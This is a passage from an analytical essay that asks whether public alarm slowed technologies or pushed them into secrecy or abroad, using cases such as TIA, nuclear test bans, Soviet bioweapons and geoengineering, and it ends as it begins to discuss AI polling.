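Other factors probably explain some of the contraction. Developing one modified trait and getting it approved can cost more than $100 million, which only a crop grown on a vast area will earn back. Changing a crop's flavour or nutrition is also harder than adding a gene for insect resistance. Seed companies kept investing in crops for farmers, so the range of innovation worldwide seems to have narrowed more than the total amount fell.

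Rival governments did not rush to grow the modified crops that other countries had resisted. China spent heavily on modified crops and certified an insect-resistant rice as safe in 2009, but never allowed farmers to grow it commercially, largely because the public distrusted it. China began planting modified maize and soybeans on a larger scale only in the 2020s. Russia banned the cultivation of modified crops in 2016.

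### Europe's second decision

Gene editing reopened the question, because it can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the existing rules for modified organisms. By then Argentina and the United States had exempted many of them from their own rules. After Brexit, England passed a law in 2023 to make approval easier.

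In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to relax its rules on gene-edited plants. Edited plants that could also have arisen through conventional breeding would be exempt from most of the requirements for modified crops, and individual countries could not ban farmers from growing them. Labels would be required only on seed packets, not on food. The stricter rules would still apply to plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, and to plants with genes from unrelated species. One of the European Commission's arguments for the change was that European plant breeders were falling behind foreign competitors.

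## When has alarm moved work into government or out of sight?

Public alarm can hurt companies that build reactors or sell seeds to farmers, even where the law doesn't restrict them, because they depend on customers. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories need only a government, which pays for their work and can hide it. If alarm ever drives work out of sight without slowing it, the most likely examples are in surveillance and weapons.

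### A data-mining programme under new names

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser, proposed using computers to find terrorists by searching everyday records for suspicious patterns. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, hired him to run a project based on the idea, called Total Information Awareness (TIA). The records would include airline tickets, car rentals, visa applications, medical files and credit card purchases. Most of the people in them would be innocent, but some innocent people would match the patterns anyway. One of Poindexter's own researchers accepted that there could be many false alarms.

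Opponents objected mainly to the loss of privacy. They also distrusted Poindexter, who had played a central part in Iran-Contra, the 1980s scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. In the summer of 2003 the press reported that the same office was planning a website where people could bet on events such as terrorist attacks. Poindexter resigned in August, and in September Congress closed the office and ended TIA's funding (Government Executive, *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003).

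Congress ended funding for TIA but allowed some of the work to continue. The law, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), barred every federal agency from spending money on TIA or any successor. The same section exempted a set of tools for foreign intelligence, which Congress described only in a classified annex. Agencies could use these tools only in military operations abroad, or in intelligence work overseas or against people who were not American citizens. DARPA also kept four projects that Congress considered separate from TIA, including one on speech translation.

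Five months later, *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) reported that intelligence offices had taken over some of the research. Congressional officials would not say which projects had survived. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) identified the two most important, using contract documents and unnamed intelligence sources. One was the prototype that joined TIA's tools into a single system, renamed Basketball, which a contractor was building for $19 million. The other was Genoa II, renamed Topsail, which was software to help analysts anticipate attacks. Both had gone to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts electronic communications. Some of the work continued under the same contracts.

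Alarm clearly caused this move, which took the work out of public view. It is much less clear how much of the work moved, because ARDA's budget was secret. The closure left Cycorp, one of the companies involved, with what its president called an "enormous seven-figure deficit". Basketball had full funding until at least September 2004, but nobody outside the agencies knew what became of it after that. By February 2006 the government was cancelling Topsail for lack of money. So a large share of the work on TIA's central projects moved at first, but some of it did not last long afterward.

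*The Total Information Awareness Project Lives On* (Williams, 2006) reports that the only part of TIA that definitely ended was a privacy project, meant to hide people's identities from analysts until they had evidence and authorisation to see them. A team at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had been designing a device for TIA that would do this and keep an unalterable record of every search. Harsha (2006), of the Computing Research Association, complained that supporters of a research moratorium had "just succeeded in driving the research underground". His association had wanted to let the research continue in the open but forbid the use of a system like TIA until researchers solved its privacy problems. Jim Harper, a privacy campaigner, defended stopping the research at a conference in 2004, saying that groups like his try to kill government programmes while they are small because big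 ones are too hard to kill.

People who cite TIA as proof that bans are futile often include separate surveillance programmes that would have existed anyway. ARDA had awarded $64 million for its own data-mining programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, in September 2002, a year before Congress closed Poindexter's office. At least six of its contractors also worked on TIA. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) suggested that ARDA's programme escaped notice partly because it had no polarising figure like Poindexter. Soon after the 2001 attacks, President Bush authorised the NSA to listen to Americans' international calls without warrants, a programme the New York Times revealed in December 2005. Williams found no proof that the NSA used TIA's tools in it.

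Outsiders also cannot tell whether the agencies obeyed the limit on using the tools against Americans. In February 2006 Wyden asked senior officials at a Senate hearing whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, offered to answer in a closed session.

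### Nuclear tests go underground

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive fallout on inhabited islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Fear of fallout grew through the decade. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) lists public concern about health among the reasons President Eisenhower endorsed a test ban in 1957. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. In 1962 the world's nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

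The negotiators could not agree on how to catch a country that cheated. The Americans wanted inspections to detect secret underground tests, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought inspectors would be spies. Tests above ground were easy to detect from a distance, so in August 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and left underground ones legal. President Kennedy also needed the support of his military chiefs to get the treaty through the Senate. He won their support by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories.

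The table adds up the yearly figures in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. Underwater tests count as above ground. The table shows 215 American explosions above ground, not the institute's 217, because it leaves out the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

| Country | Above ground, to end of 1963 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Above ground, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
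|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |

The treaty ended above-ground testing by both countries, but the total number of tests barely fell. From 1957 to 1963 they carried out 450 tests, 318 of them above ground. In the next seven years they carried out 424, all underground. Underground tests rose by 292, replacing 92 percent of the above-ground tests. Soviet tests fell from 188 to 110, while American tests rose from 262 to 314.

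The 92 percent figure is rough. The earlier period includes the pause of nearly three years, so it may understate how much the two countries would otherwise have tested. But the United States was already moving its tests underground before the treaty, with 57 underground tests in 1962, and some of the later ones would have happened without it.

The number of tests also doesn't show how much smaller they became. Figures in the Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* imply that the average American or Soviet underground test was about a fifteenth as powerful as the average one above ground. The largest bomb ever exploded was a Soviet one in 1961. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, which argues that bans often stop a technology rather than move it, suggests that test bans helped keep bombs from getting bigger. They may have, but both countries were also building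 more accurate missiles, which made very large warheads less useful.

Kimball and Boese conclude that the treaty did not impede American or Soviet weapons development. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, agrees that it did little to limit the two countries' arms race, but thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries by making tests much more expensive. France and China refused to sign and carried out almost 70 more tests above ground, the last in 1980. They were building their own arsenals, so these were not American or Soviet tests moved abroad.

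Few relocations have been this complete, but the tests moved only a few hundred metres underground, and the same laboratories kept designing bombs for the same governments. The treaty gave people who feared fallout most of what they wanted but did very little for those who feared the bombs themselves. They also lost allies, because the treaty removed the most visible reason for alarm. Kimball and Boese think this weakened the pressure for a complete ban on testing. Governments did not finish negotiating that ban until 1996, and it has never come into force.

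### Biological weapons after 1969

In the 1960s Americans began to criticise their government's chemical and biological weapons, partly because US forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. In March 1968 more than 6,000 sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah. Criticism peaked in the middle of 1969, when President Nixon ordered a full review of policy. On 25 November he announced the end of the country's offensive biological weapons programme.

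Alarm probably explains the timing of the review better than its result. Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons would add much to the defence of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, so the armed forces gave up something they did not greatly value. The government destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, some of them into cancer laboratories. It continued defensive research, which the later treaty also allowed.

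There is no sign that the offensive work went underground. The Soviet Union had good reason to look for a hidden American programme, but Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, concludes that its intelligence agencies never found a possible site for one. The FBI and the army had even encouraged the search by feeding the Soviets false information about biological weapons from 1965. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent told them that the United States was secretly continuing the work. The White House learned of the deception only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

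By contrast, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme a few months before their country signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and could have begun producing thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of being ordered to. The programme became illegal when the convention came into force in 1975. The West learned how large it was only after the director of one of its laboratories defected in 1989.

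The Soviet public had nothing to do with this history, although people often cite it as evidence that alarm relocates work. The programme had belonged to the state since it began in 1928. No restriction had stopped Soviet work and driven it into hiding, and Soviet citizens could not protest against the laboratories because they did not know about them.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives six reasons for the programme's expansion, none of which is public alarm. The old programme already had officials who could argue for a new one. A large civilian biotechnology industry could serve as cover. The generals wanted any new military technology that appeared in the West, and thought the balance of forces favoured the United States. They also had a good chance of keeping the programme secret.

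The remaining reason was that biologists wanted money. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind and saw that the army could pay for it to catch up. Former colleagues credited him with saying that the Party would refuse to fund ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon, though Zilinskas is not certain that Ovchinnikov said it.

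The convention's critics can fairly conclude that a government will sometimes sign a ban and break it. The original British draft would have banned research and given a right to inspect suspected sites, but American and Soviet negotiators took out both provisions, so a country that cheated ran little risk of discovery.

When the United States gave up its biological weapons, it left the field to its rival, as Kurzweil and Belrose would have predicted, and total work on such weapons may well have increased. But Soviet leaders seem to have doubted that the Americans had stopped. Zilinskas counts distrust of Nixon's decision among the influences on them. In 1972 a Soviet delegation toured the former American laboratories, and the minister who led it complained that the visit had been superficial. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, doubts that the double agent's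 messages changed the Soviet decision to expand. If the Soviets believed the Americans were still working on such weapons, they expanded to keep up with a rival rather than because the United States had withdrawn.

### Sweden and Kazakhstan

Sweden worked towards a nuclear bomb from the 1940s and could have built one by the late 1950s. At that time, most Swedes and leading members of the governing Social Democratic party favoured doing so. By the 1960s opposition was widespread. Campaigners had formed an Action Group against Swedish Nuclear Bombs, and the issue threatened to split the party. Sweden formally gave up the programme in 1968.

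In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimates that protest raised the chance of this outcome by 1 to 15 percentage points. Harrison has joined protests against AI and was guessing after a few hours' reading on each case, but even this estimate gives protest a modest role. There were other reasons for Sweden not to build a small arsenal. It might have drawn the country into a war without deterring one, and its cost would have competed with spending on the welfare state.

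Some of the Swedish work went out of sight for a while. From the late 1950s the government officially allowed its defence scientists to study only how to protect the country against nuclear attack, but they continued some bomb-design research under that heading. That research had wound down by the early 1970s. No other country took over the Swedish bomb, and it is hard to see how one could have, because Sweden wanted the weapon for its own defence and a bomb in another country's hands would not have served that purpose.

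In Kazakhstan, protesters stopped nuclear tests after testing had moved underground. Early in 1989, radioactive gas escaped from tests at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, and the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a movement to close it. The movement grew quickly because Mikhail Gorbachev's government had begun to tolerate public protest. Harrison reports that the movement forced the authorities to cancel 11 of that year's 18 planned tests. Kazakhstan closed the site in 1991, and its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, acknowledged that the protests had been decisive.

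The army had another site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, and used it for one test in October 1990. That was the last Soviet nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, so at most one of the 11 cancelled tests can have moved north, a displacement share of 9 percent or less. The timing helped the protesters. Gorbachev wanted arms control and was short of money, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991. In the 1960s, when the Soviet government faced none of these pressures, it replaced most of its above-ground tests with underground ones.

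Protest mattered less to Kazakhstan's later nuclear disarmament. The country inherited a large arsenal, and in 1992 Nazarbayev suggested keeping it for a time because he feared Russia. Kazakhstan gave up the weapons by 1995, largely because the United States offered money and technical help. Harrison estimates that protest contributed 5 to 15 percentage points.

### Solar geoengineering after Harvard

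Governments paid for all the programmes described so far, but universities did most of the early research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space. The best-known method would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, above most clouds and weather. Opponents fear that it could disrupt rainfall and give polluters an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

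Harvard scientists planned to test the idea on a tiny scale in the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). A balloon would release a small amount of mineral dust and then fly back through it to measure how the particles behaved. The first flight, planned for northern Sweden in 2021, would have tested the equipment without releasing anything. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and several Swedish environmental groups demanded that Harvard cancel it. About a month later, the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. SCoPEx never flew, and Harvard ended it in March 2024.

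Harrison thinks opposition raised the chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points, the largest effect of any weapons or geoengineering case in his study. The short gap between the letter and the suspension supports this. The effect of opposition is less clear for SPICE, an earlier British project. Its scientists planned to pump water through a hose held up by a balloon. They postponed the test in September 2011, on the day campaigners published a letter against it, and dropped it the following spring. But the lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest, because some of the engineers had applied for a patent on the technology.

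Opposition to geoengineering stopped outdoor experiments, but scientists continued to study it with computer models and in laboratories. AI Impacts's assertion that opposition has prevented even research is therefore too strong. A few people outside the universities soon tried their own outdoor experiments. In October 2021 and September 2022, an independent British researcher secretly launched balloons with equipment that cost less than $1,000. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits", released sulphur particles from balloons in Mexico. The Mexican government responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban, and the company moved its launches to the United States.

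These flights replaced hardly any of the lost research. SCoPEx was meant to take measurements, but the British researcher did not try to measure any effect on the atmosphere, and Make Sunsets released less than 10 grams of sulphur per flight, while an airliner emits about 100 grams a minute. Counting launches would wrongly suggest that the work had moved, because the flights did not produce the knowledge Harvard hoped to gain.

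Stardust Solutions is a more serious successor. Two former Israeli government scientists and a third colleague founded the company in 2023 to develop its own reflective particle and sell the technology to governments. In October 2025 it announced that it had raised $60 million, bringing its total to $75 million, and it hoped to begin outdoor tests in 2026. Its founders had not worked on SCoPEx and might have started the company even if Harvard had not withdrawn. But the withdrawal still mattered, because university scientists would normally have supplied independent experiments, and a government deciding whether to hire Stardust would have few to check the company's results against.

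The British government has meanwhile begun to pay for the research openly. In May 2025 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds unusually risky science, announced about £57 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate. Five of them proposed small outdoor experiments, including one that would expose a few milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere inside a balloon's payload and bring it back. Parliament had exempted ARIA from the freedom of information law when creating it, which worried people who wanted to scrutinise the agency. But ARIA published its list of projects and required environmental assessments and consultation with local people before any outdoor work. The SPICE team had given up 13 years earlier, so British opponents won a long delay, followed by a public programme with more safeguards.

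The work has also met opposition in the places it moved to. In 2025 Florida made it a crime to release substances to change the weather, the temperature or the amount of sunlight, partly because some voters believe that ordinary aircraft trails are secret chemical sprays. A company can avoid Harvard's critics and still be subject to a state ban. By the end of 2025 nobody was known to have taken the measurements that SCoPEx had planned.

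### The cost of working in secret

People who argue that alarm moves AI work rather than slowing it usually assume that a secret programme works about as well as an open one. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross tested how secrecy affects invention. During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25. The inventors could not publish their inventions or freely sell them. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could see what had become of the inventions and the firms behind them.

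Firms that had received secrecy orders shifted their patenting to other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small and new firms accounted for the shift, as Clancy noted in his review. Later inventors also built less on the secret inventions than on comparable open ones, because they could not learn about the secret ones at the time. Secrecy kept the technology out of public view, as the government intended, but it also slowed follow-on work.

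Those secrecy orders came from military need, not public alarm, and applied to private inventors who received no state funding in return. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worked under much stricter secrecy and succeeded in about three years, but it cost around $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. Secrecy makes displaced work less productive because it cuts researchers off from one another, and only a government willing to spend on the Manhattan Project's scale can be confident of making up the loss. TIA's two main projects went to a little-known office with eight technologists, and one of the projects had run out of money within three years.

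## What separates the cases that slowed from those that moved?

Congress ended TIA and Harvard ended SCoPEx, both after public objections. Much of TIA's data-mining work continued inside the intelligence agencies, but nobody took over SCoPEx's balloon measurements. One difference is that the US government still wanted the data-mining tools and could pay for them in secret.

The table compares thirteen cases to see whether that difference, or some other, explains the rest. Mobility means how easily the work could have continued elsewhere. Outcome means what happened to the work that people objected to, and leaves out growth in other places that would probably have happened anyway, such as the Soviet expansion in biological weapons. All the ratings are rough judgements, and a specialist might change several.

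| Case | Who did the work | Military value | Commercial value | Mobility | Ease of concealment | Countries sharing the objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American stem cell research | Universities | None | Uncertain | High | Medium | Some | Both |
| Recombinant DNA | Universities | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Many | Slowed briefly |
| Mitochondrial replacement | Clinics, universities | None | Low | High | Medium | Some | Both |
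| Births from edited embryos | Lone scientists, small companies | Doubtful | Low so far | High | High | Many | Slowed |
| American medical implants | Companies | None | High | Medium | Low | One | Slowed |
| Western nuclear power | Utilities, manufacturers | Low | High | Low | Low | Many | Slowed |
| Modified crops in Europe | Seed companies | None | High | High for laboratories, low for farms | Low | Many | Both |
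| Outdoor geoengineering tests | Universities | Low | Low | High | Medium | Some | Slowed |
| TIA | Government contractors | High | Low | High | High | One | Moved |
| Nuclear tests above ground | Governments | High | None | High | Low | Many | Moved |
| Nuclear tests in Kazakhstan | Soviet government | High | None | Medium | Medium | One | Slowed |
| American biological weapons | Government | Low | None | Medium | High | Many | Slowed |
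| Swedish nuclear bomb | Government | Disputed | None | Low | Medium | One | Slowed |

### Conditions for moving and for slowing

Eight of the thirteen cases mainly slowed, two mainly moved and three did both. In the two that moved, a government was paying for the work and still wanted it after the public had objected. The restrictions also let the work continue legally without leaving the country, because Congress exempted foreign intelligence from its ban on TIA and the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests. The Kazakh tests fit this pattern worst. The Soviet army had a second legal site but hardly used it, probably because Gorbachev wanted fewer tests anyway.

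Civilian work seems more likely to slow without relocating when other countries object too, but the pattern is weak. Many countries objected to four of the eight civilian technologies, and three of those four slowed without much relocation. Of the other four, two slowed without much relocation and two slowed but also relocated. If the loss of reactor exports to Russia counted as relocation, the difference between the groups would vanish. American medical implants fit the pattern worst, because only American courts had frightened the suppliers, yet foreign firms did not take over the lost work.

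Work can move only if it is portable, but much portable work stopped instead. A small team with a good laboratory could create stem cell lines or replace mitochondria almost anywhere, and some of that work did go abroad. Embryo editing is just as portable, but the companies that looked for foreign bases have produced no known pregnancies. They still needed investors and scientific colleagues, many of whom objected regardless of where the clinic was.

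Commercial value pushed work abroad less reliably than the relocation argument implies. Of the four technologies with high commercial value, only modified crops moved substantially. Mitochondrial replacement went to Mexico although very little money was at stake.

Three of the technologies were easy to hide, but only TIA is known to have carried on for years in secret. Companies have to show results to customers and scientists have to publish, so lasting secrecy mostly suits a government that wants the result for itself. American biological weapons fit this explanation less well. The government could have hidden a programme, but there is no sign that it did, perhaps because the armed forces had never valued the weapons much.

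*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies a related problem in arms control. It considers how easily an inspector can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into the wider economy. Biotechnology is difficult on both counts. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, as War on the Rocks points out, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. These difficulties help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, though disputes over export controls and biodefence also contributed. War on the Rocks treats the computing hardware behind frontier AI (the most capable current models) as an intermediate case.

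Restrictions also last longer when the people they hurt have an alternative. Scanner makers could offer lower doses of radiation, and the UCLA chemists could study safer substances. Harrison's larger example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The United States first banned some uses in the late 1970s, and in 1987 governments agreed to large worldwide cuts. By then DuPont had realised that a global rule could create a profitable market for its substitutes. The United States also stood to gain even if it acted alone, with benefits of roughly $3.5 trillion against costs of $21 billion, so it had little reason to fear that others would take advantage of its restraint. SCoPEx fits this condition worst, because Harvard gave up the experiment with no substitute. Harrison sees no obvious substitute for frontier AI either.

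### How much difference did protest make?

The table of cases cannot show whether protest caused any of the outcomes. Harrison tried to estimate how much more likely protest made each outcome. His definition of protest includes open letters and campaigning by pressure groups.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
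| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to approvals of modified crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's nuclear disarmament | 5–15 |
| Nuclear arms treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Sweden's decision not to build a bomb | 1–15 |
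| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

Each estimate rests on two to five hours of research, so the ranges are one person's informed guesses. Harrison also corrected the original definition after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, found that it treated an event that happened as if protest had made it certain. If a cancellation had a 40 percent chance without protest and an 80 percent chance with it, the effect is 40 points, but the original definition would have given 60.

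Protest clearly contributed to Germany's nuclear exit, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the Fukushima accident and the electoral threat from the Green party. The Greens grew out of the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s and helped pass a slow phase-out when they later joined the government. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the plants, which was expected to earn their owners about €73 billion in extra profit. The Fukushima accident the next year set off mass protests, and Merkel, who was also losing state elections to the Greens, reversed the decision. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, even though energy prices had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine.

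In both cases where Harrison compares national and international outcomes, protest had more effect on the national one, as one would expect if protesters mainly influence their own governments. Protest did more to change Reagan's policy than to produce the later treaties, and more to bring about national bans on CFCs than the stricter global rules. Harrison also notes that both of the cancelled geoengineering projects belonged to universities, which are probably easier to embarrass than large companies. He suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still dominated research.

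None of these figures measures relocation. For example, the estimate that protest made Germany's nuclear exit 10 to 30 percentage points more likely doesn't show whether anyone built more reactors elsewhere as a result.

### Technologies that people gave up

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The group has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Nobody ran a challenge trial for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines through the usual process. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that avoiding challenge trials during the pandemic lost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives.

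AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that such caution can last because officials take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well and rarely suffer for refusing. A restriction can therefore remain after the alarm behind it fades, which partly answers Clancy's argument that strong restrictions are hard to keep. Limits on use also slow development. After about 1970 American utilities built fewer reactors, so engineers learned less about building them cheaply, and the high price discouraged further orders.

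AI Impacts thinks the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show real resistance to temptation is that nobody may have been able to collect the gains. Pfizer would not have earned trillions of dollars by finishing its covid vaccine two months earlier, and much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power would have gone to people breathing cleaner air. AI Impacts expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create, which would make restraint harder. It also warns that a slowdown as large as nuclear power's might not be enough, because a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, while the danger from reactors grows roughly in proportion to their number.

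AI Impacts also explains in its essay on bans why restricted work might not move. Most innovation in an industry happens in centres in one or a few cities. These centres are hard to build and maintain, so when regulation destroys one, it does not usually reappear abroad. During the pandemic, Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines worked less well because the best medical research was still in the West. The fall in implant patents fits this account, but China's skill at building reactors cheaply fits it badly. However, China took decades to acquire that skill, and some of its newest designs derive from American and German reactors of the 1960s.

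*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, covers a wider range of cases. It reports that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, never got past the design stage. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

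Much of this restraint had nothing to do with public alarm. Some projects cost too much or lost out in bureaucratic disputes, and Maas finds only a few in which concern about risk, treaties or public pressure seems to have been decisive. He also thinks AI lacks several features that made past restraint easier, such as a long period of development with nothing to sell, or a single institution in control. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts essay similarly argued that politicians will see AI's benefits much sooner than they did with reactors, because a company can train and release a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Maas also found public aversion to AI weak or missing, but he was writing in August 2022, before the first open letter asking for a pause.

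### Do general-purpose technologies always spread?

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that the branches of technology are too intertwined for anyone to stop a dangerous one without stopping all technological progress. He thought attempts to keep military science separate from open science worked for perhaps five years.

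Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023, written with Michael Bhaskar) that useful technologies get cheaper and spread unless something stops them. He thinks this is especially true of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which change much of the economy. According to a review from Air University, he counts 24 earlier ones, all of which spread around the world. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan's rulers shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave way. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception because they are so hard to make. Suleyman expects AI to spread like the others because it is getting cheaper by the month and promises large profits.

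The list of 24 is weaker evidence than it seems, because people call a technology "general-purpose" only after it has spread through the economy. The list therefore could not include a technology that people stopped early.

Harrison replies that even if such technologies always spread in the end, a delay may still be worth having. Suleyman partly agrees. *AI's Wave*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that he accepts the wave can be slowed for a time in some areas and suggests export controls as one way to do it. Two years later he went further. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that people should understand the routes away from superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as well as those towards it. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) then reported his promise that Microsoft would stop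 developing any system that might "run away from us". One company's promise does not refute a claim about the whole world, but it makes little sense if refusing to build is not an option.

Harrison's other reply is that individual inventors developed the telephone and the petrol engine, whereas a handful of very large companies build frontier AI, so a government that wanted to stop them would have few companies to deal with. AI Impacts adds that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain. Experience with arms control supports the point, since *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) reports that agreements are harder to maintain when more parties have access to the technology.

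A restriction is easier to enforce when there are few developers, but their number does not determine where the work goes next. Only a few companies developed modified seeds, and BASF still moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. Large companies can also lobby against restrictions. Another reader, Mikhail Samin, objected that none of Harrison's examples involved companies prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison answered that technology companies spent hundreds of millions a year, which he thought was similar to what biotechnology companies had spent on modified crops. But his own figure for biotechnology lobbying in the United States is just over $140 million in total from 1998 to 2003, which is far less per year.

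The number of developers could also grow. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a worldwide limit on AI training that would keep large clusters of chips in monitored data centres. The plan would also restrict research into training models across scattered computers, because these methods would make the limit easier to evade. If someone created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it.

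Much of the disagreement between Suleyman and Harrison comes from treating invention and copying as one problem. AI Impacts argues that it is much easier to stop people from inventing something than from copying it, because someone copying already has a design and can see the benefits. The Ottoman and Japanese rulers tried to keep out things that foreigners had already built. Their failure is therefore a good guide to how existing AI models will spread, but it is little help in predicting whether governments could stop companies from building the next ones.

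### The cases nobody counted

Famous cases make restrictions look less effective than they were. Maas argues that people remember terrible weapons and broken treaties, while weapons that nobody built become footnotes. Studies that set out to find restraint have the opposite bias. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading about abandoned technologies. Harrison chose technologies whose opponents might have succeeded. Their lists can show that alarm sometimes slows a technology, but not how often.

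Undiscovered secret programmes make alarm look better at slowing work than it is. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until 1989, and a programme that nobody discovered would appear in the table as a slowdown. The doubt is greatest for embryo editing and biological weapons, because they are easier to hide than nuclear power stations or a country's maize fields. Judging a case too early has the same effect. Outdoor geoengineering counts as slowed for now, but Stardust or the British programme may yet take the measurements that Harvard abandoned.

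Some slowdowns go unnoticed because technologies that stopped early are easy to miss. A scientist who drops an idea to avoid a public row seldom writes a paper about it. Successful protests may also be short, as one of Harrison's readers suggested, and afterwards the technology can look doomed from the start. But in hindsight people can also credit alarm or fashion with stopping something that did not work very well. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol engines, though poor batteries were surely part of the reason.

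With only thirteen cases, almost any general rule is open to doubt, whichever side it favours. Even if each of the table's six characteristics had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations. If the cases were a random sample, finding two complete moves among them would be compatible with a true rate of complete moves anywhere between 2 and 45 percent. But the cases are not a random sample, and some influenced one another. For example, the same American budget rule blocks both embryo editing and mitochondrial replacement.

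A better study would define the whole set of relevant technologies, then classify each by written rules, as Vaynman and Volpe did for arms control. The nearest thing for technological restraint is Maas's list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper investigation.

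## Has public alarm slowed AI so far?

AI is missing from the comparison of thirteen technologies because its outcome is not yet known. By December 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, cities and counties in most states had tried to pause data centres, and California had sued OpenAI. These facts alone don't show a slowdown, because alarm can slow AI only by reducing something developers need, such as building sites, money, staff or permission to train and release their models.

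### What people tell pollsters

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Across the polls, between 55 and 77 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
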